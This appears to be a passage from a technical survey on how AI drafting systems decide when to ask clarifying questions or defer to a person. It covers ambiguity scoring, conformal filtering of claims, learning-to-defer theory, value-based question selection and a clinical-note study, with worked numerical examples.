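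4. The entropy over the groups is the score, and a high score means the system should ask.

For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model's clarifying question was whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Eight of ten simulated users meant awards won, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. For "There, on the trunk", a sentence to translate into French, the simulated users split 60–40 between the back of a car and a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits. If the system can ask only one question, it should ask about the trunk, because the user's meaning is less certain there.

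Zhang and Choi tested the method with GPT-3 and two Llama 2 chat models on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They prepared the clarifying questions and answers separately, using a model that was given the possible readings, so the test measured only how well the method chose when to ask. With good answers, GPT-3's accuracy on the ambiguous translations rose from 50% to 86%.

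Choosing when to ask was much harder. INTENT-SIM had the best AUROC in four of six combinations of model and task, but the figures ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. When the system could ask about only 10% of requests, it captured 6% to 24% of the improvement available from asking about all of them, compared with 10% for random selection. The paper's headline claim, that the method doubles the gain from random selection, holds in only one of the six combinations, and in another the method did worse than random.

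These are very old models, and a current one would probably simulate users better. But the design measures disagreement only on the question the model generates, and better models won't necessarily remove that limit. If the question to the seller is about the pick-up time, the simulated sellers may all agree, and the liability clause never comes up.

### Scoring the request separately

Matsnev tried a simpler method in 2026, prompting an agent at each step to rate its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request. On the uncertainty scale, 0 means the goal allows only one reading, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent has to ask the user.

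The test used five models, including GPT-5.1, on simulated shopping and household tasks. Half of the tasks had details removed, so "a black leather bag" might become "a bag". If the agent asked about a missing detail, it received the full request. The baselines were two prompts that asked for a single confidence figure, one of which also kept earlier figures in the agent's history.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the agent's questions that were about incomplete tasks) and recall (the share of incomplete tasks that the agent asked about).

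| Average F1 over five models | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One figure | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One figure, kept in the history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Two figures | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The improvement over a single figure is large, but from a very low starting point. When half of the tasks are incomplete, an agent that always asks has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67. The two-figure prompt only just matched that score on the household tasks and fell well short of it on shopping. An agent that always asks would be unbearable to use, so F1 probably isn't the right measure for a drafting system. Precision and recall are more informative separately. On the household tasks, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions were justified, but it missed half of the incomplete tasks there and about nine in ten in shopping.

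The extra instructions may also have distracted the models. Across the study's five sets of tasks, average success fell from 28.6% with one figure to 27.0% with two, a small drop that could be partly chance because each method had only one run per task. Matsnev also found runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and very little on the task. This tentatively supports looking for gaps in a separate step, so that the drafting model can concentrate on the draft.

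Stated confidence was far too high throughout. For GPT-5.1, the expected calibration error ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points. The stated confidence levels were still somewhat useful for ranking, but a system that used them directly in the cost rule would fill far too many gaps.

### Confidence in a long document

The system has to split the draft into separate claims and estimate its confidence in each. A single confidence estimate for a whole contract is of little use, because the reader needs to know which clause to check.

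Combining those estimates is risky because errors tend to occur together. A system that gets the sale date wrong may also get the registration deadline, the insurance date and the date of the first payment wrong. If a contract has 50 details, each 99% certain, the chance of at least one mistake is 39% when errors are independent. If all 50 details depend on the same reading of the seller's message, the chance is only 1%, but a misreading makes all 50 wrong. The expected number of errors is 0.5 in both cases.

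A confidence figure combined across the steps of a run may also reflect little more than the number of steps. Matsnev found that the geometric mean of the confidence figures from every step predicted failure on household tasks very well. Random numbers predicted it about as well, apparently because failed runs had more steps.

Conformal methods set a tolerated failure rate first and then remove claims until the draft meets it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) sets out the version that Mohri and Hashimoto published in 2024. Applied to drafting, it would work like this:

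1. Collect *n* past drafts and have somebody check every claim in them.
2. Score the system's confidence in each claim.
3. For each draft, record the highest confidence that any wrong claim received.
4. Sort these *n* numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the tolerated failure rate.
5. In a new draft, remove every claim that doesn't score above this number.

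Suppose nine past letters give 0.20, 0.35, 0.41, 0.50, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.91. For a failure rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the cut-off is 0.78. For 10%, it is 0.91. For 5%, the position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth value, so nine letters are too few for that guarantee and the system would have to remove everything.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *α*, all the claims remaining in a draft are correct. If *α* is 10%, at least nine drafts in ten should contain no errors. The guarantee holds even when errors within a draft are related, because each past draft contributes only one number.

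The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The new draft has to be exchangeable with the checked ones, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. A builder who calibrates on letters to landlords and then drafts employment contracts, or who switches models, loses the guarantee. The people checking the claims also have to be right, which for private facts means asking the users. Finally, the method assumes that a text is correct whenever each claim in it is. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this last assumption for chains of reasoning, where a step can lose its support when the filter removes an earlier one. The same thing can happen in a contract, where "within ten days of that date" becomes meaningless if the filter removes the sale date.

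The guarantee also holds only on average, so a system could meet a 10% failure rate overall by doing very well on simple letters and badly on contracts. *Conformal Policy Control* describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that makes the guarantee hold for different groups of requests, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also addresses guarantees by group.

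The guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor, but the result is much less useful. If wrong claims often score high, the cut-off will also be high and few claims will pass it. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests the method on answers based on retrieved documents and concludes that its effectiveness depends critically on the scores. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends the tests to several rounds of searching and notes that a stricter target can leave the response empty.

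An empty response may be acceptable from a chatbot, but a drafting system can't simply delete the price from a contract. It can replace the claim with a placeholder, which asserts nothing, so the guarantee still holds. It could also make the claim less specific, for instance by changing "on December 20" to "in December". The calibration would then have to use the less specific wording too, and raising the cut-off must never make the text more specific.

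### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience is a quiz that measures how often models guess when they don't know something. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined).

The rate is the number of questions a model guessed wrongly on, divided by the number it didn't answer correctly rather than by all its answers. The current version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and models answer them without tools.

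Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate doesn't fall steadily with newer models, since GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was at 50%.

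A low rate can come at the price of fewer answers. The October results also give each model's score, which in the original quiz was the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If that still applies, and ignoring partly right answers, the figures convert roughly to coverage and selective risk:

| Model | Right | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 83% | 21% |
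| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 63% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 50% | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most right answers and by far the most wrong ones. Which model is best depends on how much harm an error does. Nobody outside Google knows how many right answers Argon withheld. About 96% of the answers Argon gave were right, which would still be below the threshold for the car's price.

The quiz is only partial evidence of how well a model handles a user's private facts. Its questions come from authoritative publications and are deliberately unambiguous, with all the context needed for a single correct answer, so they test recall and willingness to admit ignorance. The price that the seller and Reed Thomas agreed on was never published, so a model can't recall it even partially, and any figure it doesn't find in the supplied material is a guess. A drafting system needs to recognize such guesses,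 and a good memory for case law won't help it do that.

The instructions also differ. Jackson and colleagues told models to answer only if they were confident, and that declining was better than being wrong. A request for a finished contract encourages guessing, because declining leaves a gap in the document, and a required field can encourage it even more, as it did in Usman's experiment. So while a high hallucination rate is a reason to be wary of a model's guesses, a low one doesn't show that the model will leave the price blank.

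## Learning from past cases when a person should decide

A builder who sets a confidence threshold assumes that the person is a safe fallback. The earlier rule for asking allowed for human error, but it used the same probability *q* of the person being right for every gap. People are more reliable about some things than others, and they may do worst on the gaps that are hard for the machine. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that looks for skin cancer and passes difficult cases to a doctor. The program is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment, so a threshold sends those to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at it, the program should decide despite its low confidence.

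Madras and his co-authors called their alternative "learning to defer". The system uses records of past cases to estimate whether it or a person is likely to do better on the next one.

### The objective and the best rule

Let *x* be everything the system knows about a gap, including what kind of gap it is. The machine would fill in *h*(*x*), the person would answer *g*, and the correct value is *y*. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the system defers to the person and 0 if it fills the gap. An error costs 1, whoever makes it, and a consultation costs *a* in the same units. Learning to defer looks for the *h* and *r* that minimize the average, over all cases, of

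(1 − *r*(*x*)) · [*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) · ([*g* ≠ *y*] + *a*),

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The decision about one gap doesn't change the loss on any other, so the system can simply take the cheaper option each time. If the machine's best guess is right with probability *p*(*x*) and the person with probability *q*(*x*), filling costs 1 − *p*(*x*) on average and deferring costs 1 − *q*(*x*) + *a*. The system should therefore defer when

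*q*(*x*) − *a* ≥ *p*(*x*).

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove this for the case where consulting the person carries no penalty, and note that a penalty is easy to add. If *q*(*x*) is the same for every gap, the rule becomes a fixed threshold. Madras and colleagues also proved a version of this, showing that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the person's loss is constant.

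Suppose a system is drafting a letter to a landlord about a leak and can ask the tenant questions, each of which lowers its score by 0.05. One version of the system assumes that tenants are right 95% of the time, so it asks whenever its own confidence is below 90% (all figures are invented). The other version has learned how reliable tenants are about each kind of gap.

| Gap | System right | Tenant right | 90% threshold | Learning to defer |
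|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which pipe failed | 40% | 20% | Ask | Fill |
| When the leak began | 55% | 90% | Ask | Ask |
| Monthly rent | 92% | 99% | Fill | Ask |
| Landlord's address | 97% | 90% | Fill | Fill |

The threshold gives an expected loss of 1.11 over the four gaps, and learning to defer gives 0.84. Even the best possible threshold only lowers the loss to 1.09, because any threshold low enough to avoid asking the tenant about the pipe also drops the question about when the leak began.

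A system that names the wrong pipe 60% of the time still writes poor letters, and it would do better to write "a pipe". The theory covers only two options, so a builder has to add neutral wording and placeholders as further options, each with its own penalty.

### Training the rule

Real decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate, so Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers. In one experiment, a simulated judge and a model predicted which defendants would reoffend. The judge had information that the model lacked, but the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The trained system learned to defer more often on older defendants, where the judge was reliable. A simpler version, which set thresholds on the model's score, couldn't have learned this because it had no access to the defendant's age when deciding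 whether to defer. The best combinations of judge and model were more accurate than either alone. A drafting system's decision to hand back a gap should likewise depend on the kind of gap as well as the system's confidence.

The objective is hard to train on directly. Developers train a neural network by making many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss counts errors, there is usually no such direction, because a tiny adjustment usually changes no decisions and the number of errors stays the same. Developers therefore minimize a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing it leads to the same decisions as minimizing the real loss.

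Mozannar and Sontag built a consistent surrogate by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The model scores every possible value and also scores deferral, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If *s*(*y*) is the share of the correct value and *s*(defer) the share of deferral, the loss on a past case is

−log *s*(*y*) − [*g* = *y*] log *s*(defer).

The first term rewards the model for favouring the correct value. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases that the person got right. At the minimum, the machine's best guess has a share of *p*/(1 + *q*) and deferral has *q*/(1 + *q*). The system chooses the larger share, so it defers when *q* is greater than *p*. For the start of the leak, the shares are 0.55/1.9 = 0.29 and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the system defers.

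Consistency can matter in practice. When Mozannar and Sontag extended Madras and colleagues' loss to an image-recognition task with ten classes, the system learned never to defer. The model's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the simulated expert's did not change, so deferring never looked worthwhile.

A more obvious approach is to train one model for the task and a second to predict when the person will be right, then choose the task model or the person, whichever is more likely to be right. This is also consistent, but it can need more data. With 2,000 training images, it reached 62% accuracy, compared with 70% for the joint method. It may still be the practical choice for a drafting product, since many builders can't retrain the language model they use.

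Builders will also have far more documents than recorded human answers. Mozannar and Sontag tested this situation with image labels from real people, which they had for only 5,000 training images. They trained a model on those to predict where people make mistakes, then used its predictions in place of the missing human labels for another 50,000 images. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time. The method with separate models was right 95.1% of the time, no better than having a typical annotator label everything (about 95.2%).

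Dividing work between a model and a person can also make a system less fair. On a task of detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the model alone and 3 for a simulated expert alone, but 45 when the method with separate models divided the tweets between the model and the expert. Builders should therefore compare error rates across groups of users for the whole system, not only for the model.

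### Several people to ask

A plumber might also know about the leak. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of consulting an expert as a weight times the expert's error, plus a fixed cost. With several experts, the system calculates this cost for each and picks the option with the lowest. If a plumber would be right about the pipe 95% of the time, the weight is 1, and the fixed cost is 0.30, then the expected cost of asking the plumber is 0.35. The system should ask the plumber, because the expected cost is 0.60 for guessing and 0.85 for asking the tenant.

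Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study two ways to train such a system. In the first, developers train the predictor and the deferral rule together. In the second, the predictor is already fixed and counts as one of the experts, which suits a product built on another company's language model. The paper also addresses a weakness of ordinary consistency, which assumes that training could arrive at any rule, although a real model can represent only some. Under certain conditions, minimizing the paper's surrogates also finds a rule with zero loss if the model can represent one. Earlier surrogates for several experts lacked this guarantee. Drafting will never have a rule with zero loss, so a builder should probably worry more about the quality of the records than about the choice of surrogate.

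**Limited budgets.** Standard training needs every expert's answer on every past case, so 1,000 letters with three experts would take 3,000 answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to at most one answer per case. Its algorithm picks an expert at random, then decides, partly by chance, whether to ask them. It is more likely to ask when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. To keep the averages unbiased, it weights each answer by the inverse of its chance of being collected, so an answer with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times.

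On ten datasets, this was about as accurate as standard training and used less than 40% of the expert answers. Part of the reduction is automatic, since asking at most one of two experts halves the number of answers. The experts were simulated, each perfect on one class and guessing on the rest. DeSalvo and colleagues also assume that the correct answer to every training case is already known. Few users would tolerate questions the system could already answer, so a builder who wants to measure people this way would have to pay testers.

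**Queues.** A lawyer with twenty drafts waiting will answer the next question late, and that question will delay the ones behind it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) include these delays in the penalty for deferring. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. An expert is free to take a question in 35% of rounds. By their formula, deferring can be worthwhile only if the model's answer has less than about a 69% chance of being right, even when no other questions are waiting. If experts always replied at once, the limit would be 75%. As the queue grows, the limit falls below 69%.

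The experiments used small Qwen models on mathematics and medical exam questions, and measured confidence by agreement among 20 answers. The method had to learn from expert reviews how accurate the model was at each level of agreement. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time, and a policy that trusted agreement without learning from reviews had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning policy. On the mathematics questions, that policy did about as well as the main version of the learning method, so the value of learning from reviews depends on how misleading the confidence scores are.

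If the gap concerns what somebody saw or agreed to, a long queue is a reason to leave a placeholder, not to guess.

**Tired reviewers.** Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. In a much easier image-labelling task, nine annotators passed the official attention checks but lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. Mou and colleagues' deferral rule uses the expert's recent record, so *q* can change during the day. With simulated experts on three tasks, this was consistently more accurate than ignoring the time. Clinicians who answer questions about notes at the end of a shift may well become less accurate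 too.

### Correcting an answer before using it

The methods so far use a person's answer as given. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, consider a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts may not be worth the fee if used unchanged, but subtracting the bias makes them useful. In their method, the system chooses an expert and a correction formula, pays for the answer, and applies the formula. While the formula is still crude, the expert looks worse than it is, so the system rates experts optimistically when it has little data on them. Otherwise it might stop buying answers before learning how to correct them.

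On one synthetic and three weather datasets, the method's total cost was 2% to 7% lower than that of the best of seven other methods, all of which used answers without changing them. When the fee for an answer rose fiftyfold on one dataset, the share of rounds in which the system bought one fell from 96% to 0.1%.

The experts here were software or simulated sensors making numerical forecasts, and the system saw the true outcome after every round, which rarely happens in drafting. But a drafting system can still treat a person's answer as evidence. Tenants may date a leak from when they saw the stain, so their dates may run late, and a firm with enough plumbers' reports could estimate by how much. The system shouldn't quietly change "I noticed it on March 3" to March 1, because the sentence is the tenant's testimony. It could keep the sentence and, if the tenant agrees, add that the leak may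 have started earlier.

### Gaps that depend on each other

Most of this theory treats each case separately and assumes it has one correct label. Handing a whole contract back to a human is too crude, but deciding about each gap in isolation may lead the system to ask unnecessary questions, since an answer about the sale date can also settle the registration deadline.

The closest work, *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025), defers parts of an output. In its news-summarization test, a small language model wrote a summary of up to 20 tokens and could hand individual tokens to a larger model. The small model then continued from the larger model's choice, so an early correction could prevent later errors. Rayan and Tewari measured how fast quality improved as more tokens went to the larger model, compared with deferring at random. Deferring single tokens improved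 this measure by 7.6%, handing over everything after a chosen point improved it by 2.4%, and the best method for deferring whole summaries improved it by 0.4%.

The gains are modest, and asking a person to supply one word at a time is impractical. But the result supports first settling the gaps that others depend on. For example, if a system gets the sale date first and works out the deadline from it, it may not need to ask anything else.

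### Choices with no correct answer yet

If the gap is a choice, such as whether the seller accepts liability for defects, whatever the seller decides is correct, so *q* is 1 by definition and under the rule the system should ask unless *p* exceeds 1 − *a*. But *p* is hard to estimate. Suppose 95% of past sellers signed the as-is contract that the system drafted. They may have wanted those terms or never thought about them. A system trained on these signatures would become more confident in its default each time a seller left it unchanged.

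It seems best to use a learned rule only for facts that somebody can check later, and to keep a fixed rule for commitments and other choices that matter.

### What to log and how the logs mislead

For each past case, Mozannar and Sontag's method needs the input, the correct answer, and what the person decided. Ordinary drafting logs rarely contain all three, so a product would have to collect whatever is missing.

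| Record | What it helps estimate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The system's best guess and confidence, even when it asks | *p* | Nobody may ever establish the true value |
| Each question, who answered it, the answer and the time | *q* | Nobody checks the answer, or the person just agreed with a suggested value |
| Edits to filled-in values | The system's errors | The parties changed the price, or the user preferred another date format |
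| Abandoned questions | *a* | The user didn't know, didn't care, or had to leave |
| Later evidence, such as a plumber's report | The correct value | It exists for few drafts, and a signed contract may only repeat the system's mistake |

The most dangerous mistake is to count an unedited value as correct, since reviewers often don't check. Suppose a system fills in 1,000 dates and gets 900 right. Reviewers check a random 30% of them and correct every error they see, which makes 30 edits. Counting every unedited date in the log as correct gives an accuracy of 97%, when the true figure is 90%. If users would be right 98% of the time and one wrong date is as bad as 20 questions, the system should ask whenever its accuracy is below 93%, but the 97% estimate would lead it to stop asking.

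Once a drafting system starts filling a kind of gap itself, it may never find out that it should have asked a person. Saketos and colleagues describe the same problem in a system that learns whether an answer was right only if it sends that answer to an expert. A few lucky results can make the system overestimate the model's accuracy at a given confidence level, and it then stops collecting the reviews that would correct the estimate. Their method avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in.

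A drafting product can do the same. It also needs checks that don't depend on a reviewer noticing a problem. For example, the builder could pick a random 2% of filled-in values and have staff compare them with records, or ask the user for the value without showing the system's guess. If the sampling rate differs between kinds of gap, the builder can weight the results as DeSalvo and colleagues do. Values that reviewers chose to check can't replace a random sample, because people tend to check what looks wrong.

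Abandoned questions need similar care. If the system treats each one as a wrong answer, it will learn to guess for the users who are hardest to reach, and these users may also be the least likely to catch a bad guess. Recording abandoned questions as missing and leaving a placeholder is safer.

A new product will have too little data about any one user, but Madras and colleagues suggest that a builder can pool decisions from many people, since people's mistakes tend to follow common patterns. A small builder could therefore start with a table of estimates of *p* and *q* for perhaps a dozen kinds of gap, instead of a trained deferral model.

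## Choosing which questions to ask

A system may find ten gaps worth asking about, but few people will answer ten questions about one letter, so it has to choose. Picking the question that removes the most uncertainty often works badly, because a system can be very unsure about something that hardly affects the draft.

### How a question can be informative and useless

Let *G* be everything the system is unsure about, such as the details of the car sale. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which its answer should reduce the entropy of *G*, averaged over the answers the person might give:

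gain = *H*(*G*) − Σ *P*(*a*) *H*(*G* | *a*).

Here *P*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a*, and *H*(*G* | *a*) is the uncertainty that remains after hearing it. If an answer completely settles one detail and has no bearing on the others, the gain is the entropy of that detail.

Here are four questions for the seller, with invented probabilities. The last column is the expected cost that a reliable answer would save, before subtracting the cost of asking. It uses the earlier costs for the price and the defects clause, and an assumed cost of 50 cents for a wrong pick-up hour.

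| Question | What the system expects | Information gain | Value to the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| What price did you agree? | 16 equally likely figures | 4 bits | $237 |
| At what hour will he collect the car? | 8 equally likely hours | 3 bits | $0.44 |
| Why are you selling? | 4 equally likely reasons | 2 bits | $0 |
| Who did you agree would pay for defects? | As-is 70%, seller liable 30% | 0.88 bits | $42 |

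If the system can ask only two questions and chooses them by information gain, it will ask about the price and the hour. It will rank the question about defects last, below the question about the seller's reason for selling, although that reason wouldn't affect the contract's wording. If it counted only uncertainty about the contract's text, it would drop the question about the reason but still rank the hour above the defects. Entropy depends only on the number of possible answers and their probabilities, not on the consequences of choosing the wrong one.

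To rank by value instead, a system can do the following for each gap:

1. Write the question and list the likely answers, with a probability for each.
2. Write the affected clause as it would read under each answer.
3. Estimate what it would cost to use the clause it would write without asking, if each answer in turn were true.
4. Average those costs, multiply by the chance that the person can answer, and subtract the cost of asking.

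A drafting system can't estimate how much harm a wrong guess would do by counting the words that would change, since "the seller is liable" and "the seller is not liable" differ by only one word.

Information gain is still useful when all the errors would do about the same harm, because it doesn't require estimating that harm. *CLAIM* (2026) estimates information gain by measuring the semantic entropy of several models' answers to a request, first on its own and then with a simulated reply to each candidate question. It picks the question whose reply lowers the entropy most.

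### Imagining the answer first

The idea of ranking questions by their likely answers predates current language models. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) gives the example of a person who asks an online forum for help with Ubuntu, an operating system, without giving the version. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking for the make of the wifi card is pointless, because the answer is unlikely to help. Asking whether the person runs one exact version on one exact type of processor is also poor, because a "no" would reveal very little.

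Their model scores a question *q* about a post *p* as

value(*q*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *p*, *q*) *U*(*p* + *a*),

where *U*(*p* + *a*) is how useful the post would be with answer *a* added. They collected 77,097 forum posts, each with a question somebody had asked and the answer, and trained the model on about 80% of them. For a new post, the model finds the ten most similar posts and ranks the questions people asked there.

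Ten experts judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, two experts per post. The model's top question was one of the experts' favourites 27.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a random choice and 25.2% for a similar network that didn't average over possible answers. When Rao and Daumé excluded the question somebody had actually asked, the networks no longer differed significantly. The two experts seldom chose the same favourite, but each usually found the other's favourite acceptable. So a builder probably gains more from removing useless questions than from searching for the best one.

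*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* compares the two ways of ranking more directly. With GPT-5.4-mini, two methods based on reducing uncertainty answered ambiguous questions about as well as REVOIR, which ranks by value, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. In a second test, an agent prepared meals for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With no examples to learn from, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences. An agent that always asked did about as well, but asked 11 times as many questions.

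### Information gain for agents that use tools

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. Calculating the exact information gain would require considering everything a customer might want. But in training, the researchers knew what each simulated customer wanted, so they could measure how much each question and answer raised the probability the model assigned to a written description of that customer's goal.

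In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay the difference with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange slightly lowered the average log-probability of the goal's words, from −3.26 to −3.32. Asking for the payment method raised it to −2.62, because the answer contained the gift card number. The training therefore rewarded the question about payment and penalized the request for confirmation.

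The researchers trained the model on shop tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, and tested it with five different agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task, though the paper's figures for the separate agents average 27.0%. With a larger model that lacked this training and asked 2.6 questions per task, the success rate fell slightly, to 23.0%. Most of the improvement was on the airline tasks, where it was fewer than three extra successes per agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

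How good a question sounds is a poor guide to its value. When Deng and colleagues rewarded questions that a judge model rated highly, one agent's success rate on airline tasks was 8.0%, compared with 17.3% when they rewarded information gain.

*Asking What Matters*, a software study, also found that a few well-chosen questions can be enough. An agent solved 22.4% of incomplete programming tasks without asking anything, 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, and 36.8% when a small trained model asked an average of 3.0. The type of information most strongly associated with success was what exactly had gone wrong, and 26% of the small model's questions were about this, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

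### Why facts are missing from clinical notes

In October 2026, Cohen, Shah and colleagues at Amazon published *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, the most detailed study so far of the questions a drafting system asks. They began with 3,000 real primary-care visits in the US. A language model drafted a note from the automatic transcript of each visit, and another step compared the draft with the clinician's finished note. A model then assigned a cause to each fact missing from the draft.

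| Cause | Share of missing facts | Where the fact could come from |
|---|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's record, such as a dose or past illness | 32.9% | The record |
| The clinician saw or measured it but didn't say it aloud | 32.0% | The clinician |
| It was in the transcript, but the drafting model left it out | 14.9% | The transcript |
| The speakers left it implied, as in "same as last time" | 11.2% | The clinician |
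| Other | 5.6% | Unclear |
| The clinician used everyday words where the record is specific, such as "labs" | 2.6% | The clinician |
| The transcription garbled it | 0.8% | The clinician |

A short question to the clinician could therefore recover about 47% of the missing facts. Another 48% needed a search of the record or a more careful reading of the transcript, so asking about those would waste the clinician's time. No human checked the causes, so the percentages are approximate.

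### Draft, Ask, Update

Cohen and colleagues then tested a loop with three steps:

1. **Draft.** The model writes the note, or a list of diagnosis codes for billing.
2. **Ask.** It asks one question of at most 20 words about the most important gap, or stops if no question seems worthwhile.
3. **Update.** It receives an answer of at most five words and rewrites the output, with instructions to apply only the new information.

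The system repeats the last two steps until it stops or reaches its question limit. A language model played the clinician and could see the original transcript and the correct final facts. The score for notes is completeness, the share of facts in the clinician's finished note that also appear in the draft. The score for codes is F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Question limit | Note completeness | Diagnosis-coding F1 |
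|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 48.2 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 43.0 |
| 5 | 48.8 | 44.3 |

These results are for the real visits. The simulated clinician never misremembered anything or refused to answer, so real clinicians would probably help less. For codes, the simulated clinician also had access to the diagnoses the clinic had billed.

The researchers also removed or blurred parts of public transcripts. Questions helped most when important content was missing. On a task of listing the medical orders from a visit, allowing up to five questions raised the score from 51.7 to 65.9 when parts of the conversation had been deleted, but lowered it from 70.5 to 69.1 when the transcripts were intact.

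### Why the notes barely improved

Asking five questions added only two points to the completeness of notes that lacked half their facts. The gain is small partly because each recovered fact adds only about one to five points to completeness, while one correct code can change F1 by about ten.

The system asked far fewer questions than its limits allowed. In three runs over the 3,000 notes, with limits of one, three and five questions per note, it could have asked up to 27,000 questions. It asked 9,088, or about one per note in each run. Each question raised completeness by 1.6 points on average, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

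The prompt told the model to stop if the draft already covered the transcript adequately, which probably made it stop too early, though the researchers don't test this. If a clinician listens to a patient's lungs but doesn't say the result aloud, the draft can cover the whole transcript and still lack the finding. Checking the draft against a list of what the note should contain would reveal that gap.

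The five-word limit on answers is too short for some questions. A clinical scribe whom the researchers interviewed gave "What is the patient's complete physical exam?" as a typical query. A drafting system could allow longer answers to broad questions, or break the examination into parts and let the clinician fill in several at once.

### Which questions helped

A judge model rated all 21,309 questions from the real visits, and the researchers compared the ratings with the change in score after each answer. The simulated clinician's confidence in the answer best predicted that change, with a correlation of 0.16. Harder questions helped slightly more (0.07), as did questions about more serious gaps (0.05), while questions about things already in the draft helped less (−0.05). How narrowly a question was worded made no significant difference.

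These relationships are weak. Even the clinician's confidence explains less than 3% of the variation. The system learns that confidence only after asking, so confidence can help it decide whether to use the answer but not which question to ask.

The difficulty of the questions mattered more for codes than for notes. Cohen and colleagues replayed the runs with a limit of five questions, and stopped each one at the first question above a chosen difficulty. Nearly all the improvement in the notes came from yes/no questions and requests for a single fact, such as a dose. The codes kept improving with questions that asked the clinician to choose between several technical options, such as which part of a knee cartilage was torn. Any relevant fact makes a note more complete, but a code may depend on the side of the body, the severity and the exact structure injured. But the replay may exaggerate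 the value of hard questions, because stopping at the first one also removed any easy questions that came later.

Sometimes a question is useful only in combination with another. In one example, the system asked whether this was the first visit for a knee injury, then whether the injury was to the joint itself. Neither answer changed the score. The third answer, a sprained ligament, raised F1 from 50 to 100. The correct code also records that this was an initial visit, so a method that looks only one question ahead, as REVOIR does, could undervalue the first question. Grouping gaps that determine the same clause or code would help.

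### When a question makes the draft worse

In 1,834 cases, about 9% of the total, the score fell after the update. Some of these drops may be noise, since a language model both rewrote the notes and scored them. But when another model sorted the failures, it found that in 39% the question was about something already settled, and in another 23% the question required more detail than the visit supported.

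The answers failed in similar ways. In 40% of cases, the answer added nothing new but the system rewrote the output anyway. In 32%, the answer added a detail that the source didn't support. The most common combination, 22% of all failures, was a redundant question followed by an answer that changed nothing.

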